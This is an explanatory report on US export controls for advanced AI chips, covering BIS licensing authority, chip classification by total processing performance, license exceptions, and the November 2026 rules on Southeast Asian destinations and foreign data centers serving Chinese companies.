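# How firms get permission to export US-controlled AI chips: licenses, exemptions and security requirements

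## What the controls restrict and what a permit does

The United States restricts the export of advanced chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers these controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Before a firm sends such chips abroad, or moves them from one foreign country to another, it must find out whether the EAR require a license for that shipment. If they do, the firm needs the license, or another recognized form of permission, before shipping the chips.

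The chip controls mainly target China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced them in October 2022 and revised them a year later. In the preamble to the revised version, it explained that advanced chips and supercomputers help in developing weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems, partly because AI models trained on them can improve the design of all of these (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). The agency added that it had tried not to undercut American technological leadership or interfere unduly with trade. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes the aim more bluntly, as keeping the American lead in advanced chips and AI and slowing China's development of competitive capabilities.

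### The statute behind the licenses

BIS gets its power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act, as published in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021), directs the President to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export takes an item out of the United States, and a reexport takes it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a single foreign country, even if the item stays where it is. The controls bind foreign firms as well as American ones, so a distributor in Southeast Asia that resells a controlled server has to follow the same rules as the California company that designed the server's chips.

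The Secretary of Commerce holds most of the powers to run the controls and consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The Secretary keeps the list of controlled items, prohibits unauthorized exports of them, and requires "licenses or other authorizations". The Secretary may attach conditions to these permissions and may suspend or revoke them. A separate clause allows exceptions to the licensing requirements. Every permission a chip exporter can obtain is based on one of these clauses, which BIS administers on the Secretary's behalf.

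The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not always write the rules it issues. According to its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule that BIS issued in November 2026. A firm trying to predict policy therefore has more than one office to watch.

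On paper, the Act also limits how the government may use these powers. Its statement of policy allows export controls only after full consideration of their effect on the US economy, and only to the extent necessary for national security or foreign policy. The Act states that national security requires American leadership in science and manufacturing, which in turn requires American firms that can compete in world markets. It also states that controls the United States applies alone are generally less effective when buyers can easily get the same item from foreign sources. People who think the chip rules lose American firms too many sales and people who think they let too many chips through can therefore both cite the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) describes balancing security and export competitiveness as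 a problem that Congress and the executive branch have struggled with for decades.

BIS long read these powers as not covering the sale of computing time, because it doesn't export, reexport or transfer an item. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the EAR. The November 2026 rule narrows that gap by requiring a license for the chips that go into certain data centers.

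### Why American rules reach chips made abroad

Factories in Taiwan make most of the leading AI chips, including those that Nvidia designs in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export rules apply to these chips even when they go from the factory to a customer in Asia without entering the United States.

A foreign-made item can fall under the EAR if American technology produced it. The rule for AI chips is paragraph (h) of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024). A firm applying it first checks whether the product is of a listed kind, which here means an advanced computing chip or a computer containing one. The firm then checks whether the product was made in either of two ways. The chip may be the "direct product" of specified technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR. Or it may come from a plant that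 is, or has a "major component" that is, the direct product of specified American technology or software.

The plant test is very broad because a major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. If even one essential machine is American-derived, the factory's covered chips fall under US jurisdiction, and advanced chip factories everywhere use such machines. To avoid this, a manufacturer would have to remove American tools and software from its whole production line, so a Taiwanese chip and an American one usually have the same legal status.

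The controls also used to depend on where the chip was going. The 2024 text covered goods bound for certain groups of countries, and goods going anywhere in the world to a company headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the EAR, which includes China). The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing framework that BIS never enforced, extended the scope to all destinations. BIS has since rescinded the framework but kept the worldwide scope, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

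Being subject to the EAR means that US rules apply to a chip, but those rules may well allow the shipment. For example, a covered chip that goes from Taiwan to a German manufacturer for the manufacturer's own use is subject to the EAR but ordinarily needs no license. A firm first has to determine whether the EAR applies to a chip, and then whether the shipment needs a license.

### How the rules measure a chip

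BIS sorts controlled goods by Export Control Classification Number. Advanced computing chips have the number 3A090, and computers built around them have 4A090. Related entries ending in ".z" apply to products that contain a covered chip but belong in another category, such as encryption hardware.

Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on a figure called total processing performance, or TPP. The full definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

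TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and most of the computation in AI models consists of this step. The industry counts it as two operations, hence the 2 in the formula, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed printed on the chip's datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels that advantage. For example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts. If it contains several processing units, their TPPs are added together.

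A large chip and a small one can be equally efficient, and a buyer who cannot get the large one could simply order more of the small ones. For that reason there is a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimeters of the chip's logic dies. Only dies made with modern non-planar transistors count toward the area. The two measures together give these thresholds:

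| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Suppose a company designs a data center chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600. On a die of 250 square millimeters, its density is 6.4 and it falls under 3A090.a. On a die of 400 square millimeters, its density is 4 and it falls under 3A090.b. On a die of 600 square millimeters, its density is about 2.7 and neither entry applies. The largest version is no slower, but it uses far more silicon for the same computing power, which would raise costs for a buyer assembling a large cluster.

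Neither entry covers chips below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centers. A third entry, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI processors need, when it is shipped separately. It does not cover memory already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing.

Nvidia's H200, the chip at the center of the recent argument over sales to China, makes a good worked example. NVIDIA lists its speed at 3,958 teraflops (trillion operations per second) for 8-bit numbers. Multiplying that by 8 would give the wrong answer. A footnote in the datasheet from NVIDIA (2023) marks the figure "with sparsity", which means that it assumes the chip can skip over zeros in the data, and TPP uses the rate for dense data, where there is nothing to skip. NVIDIA's datasheet for the H100, the H200's close relative, has the same 8-bit figure and a note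 that speeds without sparsity are half as high. So:

3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 teraflops, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The 16-bit figure gives the same TPP, since half of 1,979 teraflops times 16 is also 15,832. On 64-bit numbers, which matter for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI, the chip reaches 67 teraflops, and its TPP of 4,288 is below the threshold. The rule uses the highest value, however, and 15,832 is 3.3 times the threshold for 3A090.a, so the H200's performance density makes no difference.

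Nvidia's newer generation, Vera Rubin, brought in $20 billion in a single quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). The Rubin chip's TPP is harder to calculate. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood lists a system of 576 Rubin chips at 28.8 exaflops of 4-bit arithmetic, or 50,000 teraflops each, and treats this as a figure with sparsity. Halving it, as for the H200, gives 25,000 teraflops and a TPP of 100,000, which is probably too low. Nvidia also publishes a separate 4-bit figure for training, 35,000 teraflops, which seems to be the dense rate and would give a TPP of 140,000.

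Either way, the Rubin chip exceeds the threshold more than twentyfold, yet it has the same classification as the H200, because the threshold only separates covered chips from the rest and doesn't rank them. So when the government decided in January 2026 to treat H200-class chips more leniently than newer ones for China, it had to draw another line within the category.

### The forms of permission

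A firm with a covered chip to sell can be in the clear in four different ways.

In the simplest case, the shipment needs no license. Whether one is required depends on the item, the destination, the parties and the use, and many combinations require none. The firm decides this itself, without asking BIS, and bears the risk of being wrong. Its conclusion holds only for the facts it was based on. If the customer later passes the chips to someone else, that new transfer needs its own analysis.

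A license exception is a standing provision of the EAR that waives a license requirement for firms that meet listed conditions. BIS created one for chips, Notified Advanced Computing, in October 2023 and later added a companion, Advanced Computing Authorized. Under the 3A090 entry as of February 2025, these were open to the less powerful data center chips of 3A090.b and to chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more that their makers do not design or market for data centers, such as a very fast gaming graphics card. An H200 does not fit either category. According to the Morrison Foerster alert, the November 2026 rule removed several other exceptions along with the AI Diffusion Rule but kept one for Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which helps chips move through the production chain.

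A firm applies for an individual license to export, officials review the particular deal, and BIS may issue a license for stated items, parties and uses, usually with conditions. The license lifts the prohibition only for that transaction. The chip stays on the control list, so a buyer who received H200s under a license must still check whether it needs separate permission before reselling them to another company or shipping them to another country.

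With validated end user status, BIS examines a customer in advance instead of reviewing each shipment. Once BIS approves the customer, suppliers can send it the items covered by the approval without a separate license each time. For a company filling a large data center from several vendors over several years, this can matter more than any single license. However, the status requires a deeper initial examination and carries continuing obligations.

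All four routes are lawful, because the Act prohibits *unauthorized* exports and a firm that meets the terms of any route is authorized. Smuggling is the movement of controlled chips without permission, or with permission obtained by lying about the customer or the use. Public debate about chips reaching China often conflates licensed sales with smuggling. A licensed sale of H200s to a Chinese company and a concealed shipment of the same chips may add equally to Chinese computing capacity, but only the licensed sale lets officials see the transaction, set its terms and revoke permission.

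### How BIS leans when it reviews an application

BIS announces a review policy for each kind of application, so applicants know in advance how it is inclined to decide. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the license unless it finds a reason to refuse. Under case-by-case review, it starts with no presumption either way. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless there is a strong reason to grant the license.

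In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted a presumption of denial for shipments to Macau and Country Group D:5, and a presumption of approval for other destinations. The presumption of approval did not apply to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, even when they bought through operations elsewhere. The agency also added case-by-case review for certain items.

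A license requirement is useful even when BIS presumes it will approve the application. The government learns about the deal and who the parties are before the chips leave, and BIS can set conditions or identify the occasional suspicious customer. For the exporter, a presumption of approval mostly means delay and paperwork, while a presumption of denial usually means losing the sale.

A change in review policy does not remove the license requirement, though news reports tend to blur this. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the January 2026 rule as a shift from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with strict conditions, for certain chips going to China and Macau. Despite headlines about the United States "allowing" such sales, firms still had to apply for a license and BIS could still refuse, though applications now had some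 hope of success. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November 2026 rule, also uses case-by-case review, for chips going to data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau.

### Dates and a change of vocabulary

BIS released the first controls on advanced AI chips on October 7, 2022, and revised them in October 2023. It published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, and announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. The January 2026 rule took effect on January 15. The November 2026 rule took effect on November 19 and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

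The newest rule uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the older rules used "AI". In a footnote, the Bureau of Industry and Security attributes the change to Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, and explains that the new term replaces the old one. "Advanced SI semiconductors" are therefore advanced AI chips.

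## Working out whether a shipment needs a license

An exporter of AI chips must answer five questions: what the item is, where it is going, where the buyer and its ultimate parent company are headquartered, what the buyer will use it for, and whether anyone in the deal is on a restricted list. Any of the answers can create a license requirement. The exporter must answer all five even after finding one requirement, because an exception that removes that requirement may not remove another.

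The November 2026 rule changed several of the answers, and a good deal of older advice is now wrong, above all for Southeast Asia.

### What the item is

The exporter classifies the item it is shipping, so an H200 on its own is 3A090.a and a server containing H200s is 4A090.a. Resellers usually get the classification from the manufacturer, and a firm that can't determine it can ask BIS for a formal classification. The letter after the number affects which license exceptions the exporter can use.

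According to Morrison Foerster, the license requirement for the newly added countries covers related software and technology as well as hardware, so a firm may need a license to send technical documents to a country even if it has shipped no chips there. When chips ship straight from a foreign factory, the factory may have to presume that a chip is a restricted data center chip until someone shows otherwise.

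### Where it is going

The EAR sort countries into groups according to the government's reason for concern. Country Group D:1 covers national security, D:4 missile technology and D:5 arms embargoes. China, which includes Hong Kong for these purposes, is in all three. According to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, D:5 includes more than 20 countries, among them Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Sudan.

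In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the chip controls to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*. The AI Diffusion Rule then replaced the list of groups with a worldwide license requirement. It would also have put more than 120 countries under national caps on computing power, according to Gayed (2026), *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. The November 2026 rule drops the worldwide requirement and the caps. Morrison Foerster reads it as restoring the earlier requirement for those three groups and adding Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

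The 2023 version of the restored requirement exempted countries that also belong to Country Groups A:5 or A:6, which consist mostly of allies and partners. Israel is in D:4 and A:6, so it was exempt. An exporter with a customer there should check whether the current text keeps the exemption.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the five countries because it thinks chips sold there are too likely to end up somewhere else. The rule's summary describes a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and a later passage calls the risk "unacceptable". Concern about Malaysia, at least, predated the rule. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Cotton (2025), a Republican senator, called the country a high-risk transshipment point for smuggled chips, but also credited Malaysian officials with starting to crack down.

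The requirement covers both shipments to these countries and transfers within them, so a distributor with servers already in a Singapore warehouse needs a license to transfer them to a Singaporean customer. Goods in transit when the rule took effect may qualify for a 30-day grace period. A separate 90-day period applies only to data centers already supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, so a seller shipping to Jakarta can't use it.

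The Commerce Secretary may add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS has also warned that it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and that the consequences could extend to import restrictions. The rule is interim and open for public comment until January 19, 2027, so the five countries and their customers can still argue for changes.

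### The exclusion for American buyers

A shipment to one of the five added countries needs no license if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips meets a reporting requirement. Morrison Foerster describes the qualifying buyer as either the "ultimate consignee" (the party abroad that receives the goods) or the end user. The company that has to report will often be a server maker or distributor, but a cloud company that ships its own servers abroad has to report too.

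Gayed writes that the reporting requirement is in section 743.10 of the EAR and that reports are monthly, with the first cycle beginning on December 1, 2026. This account comes from an investment newsletter recommending Nvidia shares, so an exporter should confirm the timetable in the regulation. BIS made the exclusion conditional on the report, so a seller that forgets to file may have made an unlicensed export.

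There is a reasonable security argument for treating American buyers differently. American courts can easily reach the assets and executives of a company headquartered in the United States, and the reports give BIS a running record of who is receiving chips. But if a Malaysian cloud company and an American one are building data centers on the same street, only the Malaysian company has to wait for a license. Gayed counts this in the rule's favor and expects it to help American firms compete with foreign ones.

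### How Malaysia and Singapore responded

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on November 18 that operators should comply with the US chip rules. Malaysia also had questions for Washington about licensing and about data centers that serve third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). The government planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

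By December 1 Johari was asking the United States for the names of the companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that Malaysian authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they had no proper records of who the customers were. Cotton had recommended in his letter, more than a year earlier, that Washington help Malaysia screen the ownership of its new data center companies. That work, if it had begun, was evidently far from finished. The American license requirement binds the seller regardless of what records Malaysia keeps, but the seller's checks on a customer are limited by the information available about that customer.

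The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, gave parliament a more puzzling account the same day. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he said Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. It would not accept similar limits on companies from China or elsewhere that wanted to invest there and make chips for their own markets. This does not match the BIS rule, which covers advanced chips entering Malaysia and moving within it. Anwar may have been referring to a separate part of the trade negotiations. Either way, his position is compatible with the license requirement, because a Chinese company can still invest in Malaysia but needs a license to receive covered American chips there.

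Singapore's government was reviewing the rule in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

### Where the buyer and its parent have their headquarters

Under the destination rules, a seller can ship covered chips to Germany or Japan without a license. But the headquarters rule requires a license to ship them anywhere outside the United States if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, such as China. A sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Frankfurt therefore needs a license.

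Together, the destination and headquarters rules give these results for a covered chip:

| Destination | Buyer with US headquarters or parent | Buyer with headquarters or parent in D:5 or Macau | Any other buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macau or D:5 | License | License | License |
| D:1 or D:4, unless exempt | License | License | License |
| The five added countries | No license, with reporting | License | License |
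| Everywhere else | No license | License | No license |

In practice, the difficulty is identifying the customer's ultimate parent. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) advises exporters and resellers to investigate a customer's corporate structure as well as its location. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, 2026) goes further and recommends tracing the ultimate beneficial owners, which means following the chain of ownership past holding companies to the people at the top.

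### The confusion after May 2025

For about a year, many exporters were unsure whether the headquarters rule still applied to the most powerful chips. When the rule took effect on November 17, 2023, it was in section 744.23 of the EAR and covered both ".a" and ".b" items. The AI Diffusion Rule later moved the requirement for ".a" items, the class that includes the H200, into section 742.6 and made it part of the new worldwide license requirement. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and exporters could not tell whether this also suspended the older headquarters requirement for ".a" items.

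On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that the non-enforcement announcement was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt expected the decision to have little practical effect, since the office can't make BIS enforce anything, but they thought it had deepened the confusion.

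On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that exporters still needed a license to send ".a" items to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau, wherever those companies operated. BIS reasoned that this requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so the promise of non-enforcement had never covered it. BIS also said that data center operators that already held such chips did not have to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of them "until further notice", provided the operators were "bona fide", a term BIS did not define, and their activities were otherwise lawful.

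It is still disputed whether BIS closed a gap or merely denied that one existed. btw.media's *US closes offshore AI chip loophole* takes the first view and links the guidance to concern about shipments involving the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese AI companies, including in Malaysia. This view has some merit. The paragraph that required a license for an H200 going to a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had publicly promised not to enforce. BIS then left the question unresolved for a year. The passage on bona fide operators also suggests that BIS knew some companies had acquired chips in good faith, or at least that it did not want to shut down working data centers.

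Wise, by contrast, describes the guidance as clearing up an ambiguity about a requirement that had stayed in force throughout. This looks like the stronger legal position, because the paragraph remained in the EAR the whole time and a statement about enforcement does not repeal a regulation. The loophole reading also implies a result that BIS probably did not intend. BIS had left the ".b" items in section 744.23, where nobody doubted the requirement, so if the ".a" requirement had lapsed, a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia would have needed a license for a weaker chip but not for an H200.

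So the law probably had no gap, but for a year a company could read the public statements and reach the wrong conclusion in good faith. This still matters for past shipments, and Wise suggests that companies worried about earlier sales consider disclosing them voluntarily to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The question is settled for new shipments. BIS describes the headquarters requirement as existing law in the November 2026 rule, and sales to Malaysia now usually need a license because of the destination alone.

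### The use and the restricted lists

Even if the item, destination and headquarters don't trigger a license requirement, the buyer's plans can. The EAR have long restricted exports for weapons programs and certain military uses. The November 2026 rule also restricts exports for data centers that will supply Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power, if the seller knows of the plan. This applies to data centers in any country, whether the operator is American or foreign.

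The exporter then checks every party to the deal, including freight forwarders and other intermediaries, against the government's lists. The most important for chip sales is the Entity List, which names foreign companies, institutes and individuals whose involvement in a deal means the exporter needs a license for some or all items under the EAR. This requirement can apply even to products far too weak to count as covered chips.

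For now, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company does not automatically inherit the listing. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that extended the restrictions on certain listed parties to their affiliates, but it suspended the rule for a year that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027. The suspension makes little difference to the sale of an H200 to a subsidiary of a listed Chinese company, because that sale needs a license under the headquarters rule anyway. It matters more when the listed parent is in a country outside D:5 or when the product is not a covered chip. Unless BIS extends the suspension again, exporters will have to rerun these checks in January 2027.

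### The license exceptions that survive

An exporter whose shipment requires a license can look for an exception before applying. There are fewer exceptions now than there were on paper in 2025. Gayed reports that the November 2026 rule removed License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization, which was for buyers in close allied countries, and Low Processing Performance, which would have let modest orders through without a license. BIS never enforced the framework that contained them, so their removal will affect few exporters.

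The license exceptions Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA) predate the AI Diffusion Rule by at least nine months. Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip Corrections Rule Updates Controls, Offers Guidance* (2024) reported that BIS created ACA in April 2024 to pair with NAC. Both appear to survive, since neither is on Gayed's list of removals. However, the November rule amended the part of the EAR that contains them, so an exporter should read the current section 740.8 before relying on either.

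In their 2024 form, the two exceptions cover different destinations. NAC is for sales to Macau and D:5 countries, and to companies with headquarters or a parent there. The seller must notify BIS 25 days before shipping, which gives officials time to object. ACA is for D:1 and D:4 countries outside D:5, and it requires no advance notice. Both apply to .b data center chips but not to the H200. An exporter of .b chips to Thailand may not be able to use ACA, because Thailand was in neither D:1 nor D:4 under the 2024 version.

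BIS retained the license exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) from the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS originally wrote ACM for private companies that develop, produce or store chips and have no headquarters or parent in Macau or a D:5 country. A packaging plant in Malaysia might use it to receive chips for assembly, but a cloud company cannot use it to get finished chips for running AI models.

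Section 740.2 separately limits which of the EAR's general exceptions an exporter may use for advanced chips. In the April 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) amended these limits to make clear that they also apply to any buyer whose headquarters or parent is in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the buyer is located, so they still apply if a Chinese company takes delivery in Europe.

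### Four shipments

A Malaysian-owned cloud company in Johor orders 64 servers, each with eight H200s, to rent to local banks. The servers are covered items going to Malaysia, so the seller needs a license. Having harmless customers doesn't remove that requirement, although it should help the application. NAC and ACA do not cover an H200 server, and ACM doesn't help a company that wants to run the servers. If the company instead buys from a distributor with stock already in Johor, the distributor needs the license. Before November 19, BIS would not have required a license for this sale.

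Now suppose the same servers go to the Malaysian subsidiary of a cloud company headquartered in Seattle. The seller needs no license as long as it files the required report. The exclusion covers only this delivery, so if the subsidiary later sells some of the servers to the company in Johor, that transfer needs a license. If the seller knows that the subsidiary will rent out more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies, the original shipment needs a license.

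The exclusion is harder to apply if the company in Johor buys the servers and rents all of them to the one in Seattle. The party receiving the goods, or consignee, is then Malaysian, but the party using them is American. As Morrison Foerster describes it, the exclusion can be based on either the consignee or the end user, but it is unclear whether the Seattle company counts as the end user of servers it only rents. This uncertainty may explain why Malaysia wanted clarification about services to third parties. The safe course is to ask BIS or apply for a license.

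In the German case, a car-parts maker near Stuttgart wants two H200 servers for its own design work. Germany is not in any of the restricted groups, and designing car parts raises no concern. But the company's ultimate parent is in Shanghai, so the seller needs a license, as the May 2026 guidance confirmed. A seller that checked only the delivery address would miss this. If 3A090.b chips would meet the company's needs, the seller could try NAC and give BIS 25 days' notice.

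The last customer is a Saudi company building a data center in Riyadh. Saudi Arabia is in D:4, so H200 servers need a license whatever the company plans to do with them. ACA does not cover H200s, though it might cover .b chips. An American cloud company building its own data center there would also need a license, because BIS's exclusion for American buyers applies only to the five added countries.

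## Supplying computing power to Chinese companies from data centers abroad

A Chinese company can use an H200 without owning one by renting time on it over the internet in someone else's data center. Until November 19, 2026, this generally needed no US license, even when delivering the same chip to the same company would have needed one. The November 2026 rule added section 744.24 to the EAR, which requires a license for covered chips going into a data center abroad that will supply a large amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another D:5 country.

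### Why renting did not count as exporting

In October 2008 BIS received a letter asking how the EAR applied to cloud computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied in January that selling computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, because the seller "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the customer. The seller therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. The seller also was not the exporter of any results a foreign customer took away.

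Under the opinion, a seller was still exporting if it sent the customer controlled software or manuals that were not public. Americans still could not knowingly provide a service that would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. BIS also tied its answer to the facts in the request, which described customers using large pools of machines and sellers who could not see what programs those customers ran.

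Part of the letter dealt with computers exported on condition that nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, did not use them, even remotely. BIS said the condition still applied if the owner used the computer to sell a service that was itself outside the EAR. BIS could therefore already limit remote use by attaching terms to the hardware. But it waived the condition for clouds in which nobody could tell which machine a user was on. Section 744.24, by contrast, adds pooled machines together.

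The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to online stores whose customers run a program on the seller's server instead of downloading it. BIS found that this was not an export of software but might involve an export of technology.

This position became harder to defend once the headquarters rule took effect in November 2023. A Chinese firm's German subsidiary could not receive a rack of H200s without a license, but it could rent the same rack from a German cloud company.

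The AI Diffusion Rule was partly meant to restrict China's access to computing power in offshore data centers, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, but BIS never enforced it. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) cites an Axios report that the Commerce Department then delayed action for a year, despite pressure from the Treasury and three approvals from President Trump.

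The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS directly regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The November 2026 rule doesn't rely on that bill, because BIS put the license requirement on the chips, which it could already regulate, rather than on remote access. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule "materially narrows" the old position without entirely overturning it. For example, a cloud company that rents a few dozen H200s to a Chinese start-up still needs no license under section 744.24.

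### Which chips and which data centers

According to Morrison Foerster, the section covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers of chips in 3A090 (except separately shipped memory in 3A090.c), computers in 4A090, related ".z" items, and associated software and technology. It applies to the slower .b chips as well as the H200.

The Bureau of Industry and Security applies the new restrictions to data centers "wherever located" if the customer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5). The restrictions matter most in places like Germany and Japan, where a seller to a local cloud company may face no other license requirement. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes this scope correctly. Johnson mistakenly reported that the restrictions cover data centers located in the embargoed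 countries. Such a rule would add very little, because covered chips going to China already needed a license.

This license requirement does not apply to chips delivered to data centers within the United States, such as from California to Virginia, because the delivery is not an export, reexport or in-country transfer. BIS describes its concern as computing power in "foreign data centers".

### What the seller has to know

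A seller needs a license under section 744.24 only if it has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that the chips will go to such a use. The EAR's definition of knowledge, which the Bureau of Industry and Security quoted in its 2009 letter, includes certainty, near certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is so or will be.

Suppose a server maker is about to ship 200 servers, each with eight H200s, to a cloud company in Osaka. If the buyer's financing documents name a Beijing AI company as the main tenant, the server maker has knowledge and needs a license, even if the lease is still unsigned, as long as signature is highly probable. If the buyer has only Japanese customers and no plans for others, the server maker doesn't need a license under this section. If the Osaka company then signs up the Beijing tenant a year later, the Osaka company is responsible.

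The Bureau of Industry and Security requires chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls them, even through other companies. For data centers, this nearly reverses the 2009 advice that they need not ask about nationality.

### Whose use counts

As under the headquarters rule, a customer's status depends on where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, not on where its staff log in from. Access by a Shenzhen company's engineers in Dublin therefore counts as access by a Chinese company, but access by a Chinese citizen working for a Swiss drug company in Basel does not. The status of a foreign company's subsidiary in China is less clear. A Stuttgart company's Shanghai subsidiary, for example, may well have its own headquarters in China if it is a separate company run from Shanghai. An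 operator with such a customer should ask BIS.

The same test applies to companies from Russia and the other D:5 countries, though most of the public argument is about Chinese ones.

Access can be direct or indirect. If a data center in Osaka rents servers to a broker in Dubai, and the broker rents them to a company in Hangzhou, the data center is indirectly supplying the Hangzhou company. The control also covers computing power provided "for" such a company, not just "to" it. An operator that trains a model for a Chinese client and hands over the result seems to fall within that wording, even if the client never logs in.

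### How many chips make 12,000,000

The license requirement begins when the computing power supplied to these companies exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. TPP measures the speed of one chip, and the aggregate is the sum over all the chips involved. Dividing the threshold by a chip's TPP converts it into a number of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

So 757 H200s stay just below the threshold, with a total TPP of 11,984,824, and 758 exceed it, at 12,000,656. Since H200s usually come eight to a server, an operator exceeds the limit with its 95th server (760 chips). The H100 has the same TPP, so the same limit applies. TechCrunch estimated the limit at about 750 of either chip, a figure Inquisitr repeats.

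Faster chips use up the allowance sooner:

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A chip at the main 3A090.a threshold | 4,800 | 2,501 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| The fastest chip eligible for the January 2026 rule | just under 21,000 | 572 |
| Rubin, lower estimate | 100,000 | 121 |
| Rubin, higher estimate | 140,000 | 86 |

The law firm Pillsbury gives 21,000 as the upper limit for the chips that BIS now reviews case by case for China. The two Rubin figures are the estimates based on Nvidia's published speeds. By either estimate, a single system of 576 Rubin chips exceeds the threshold about five to seven times over.

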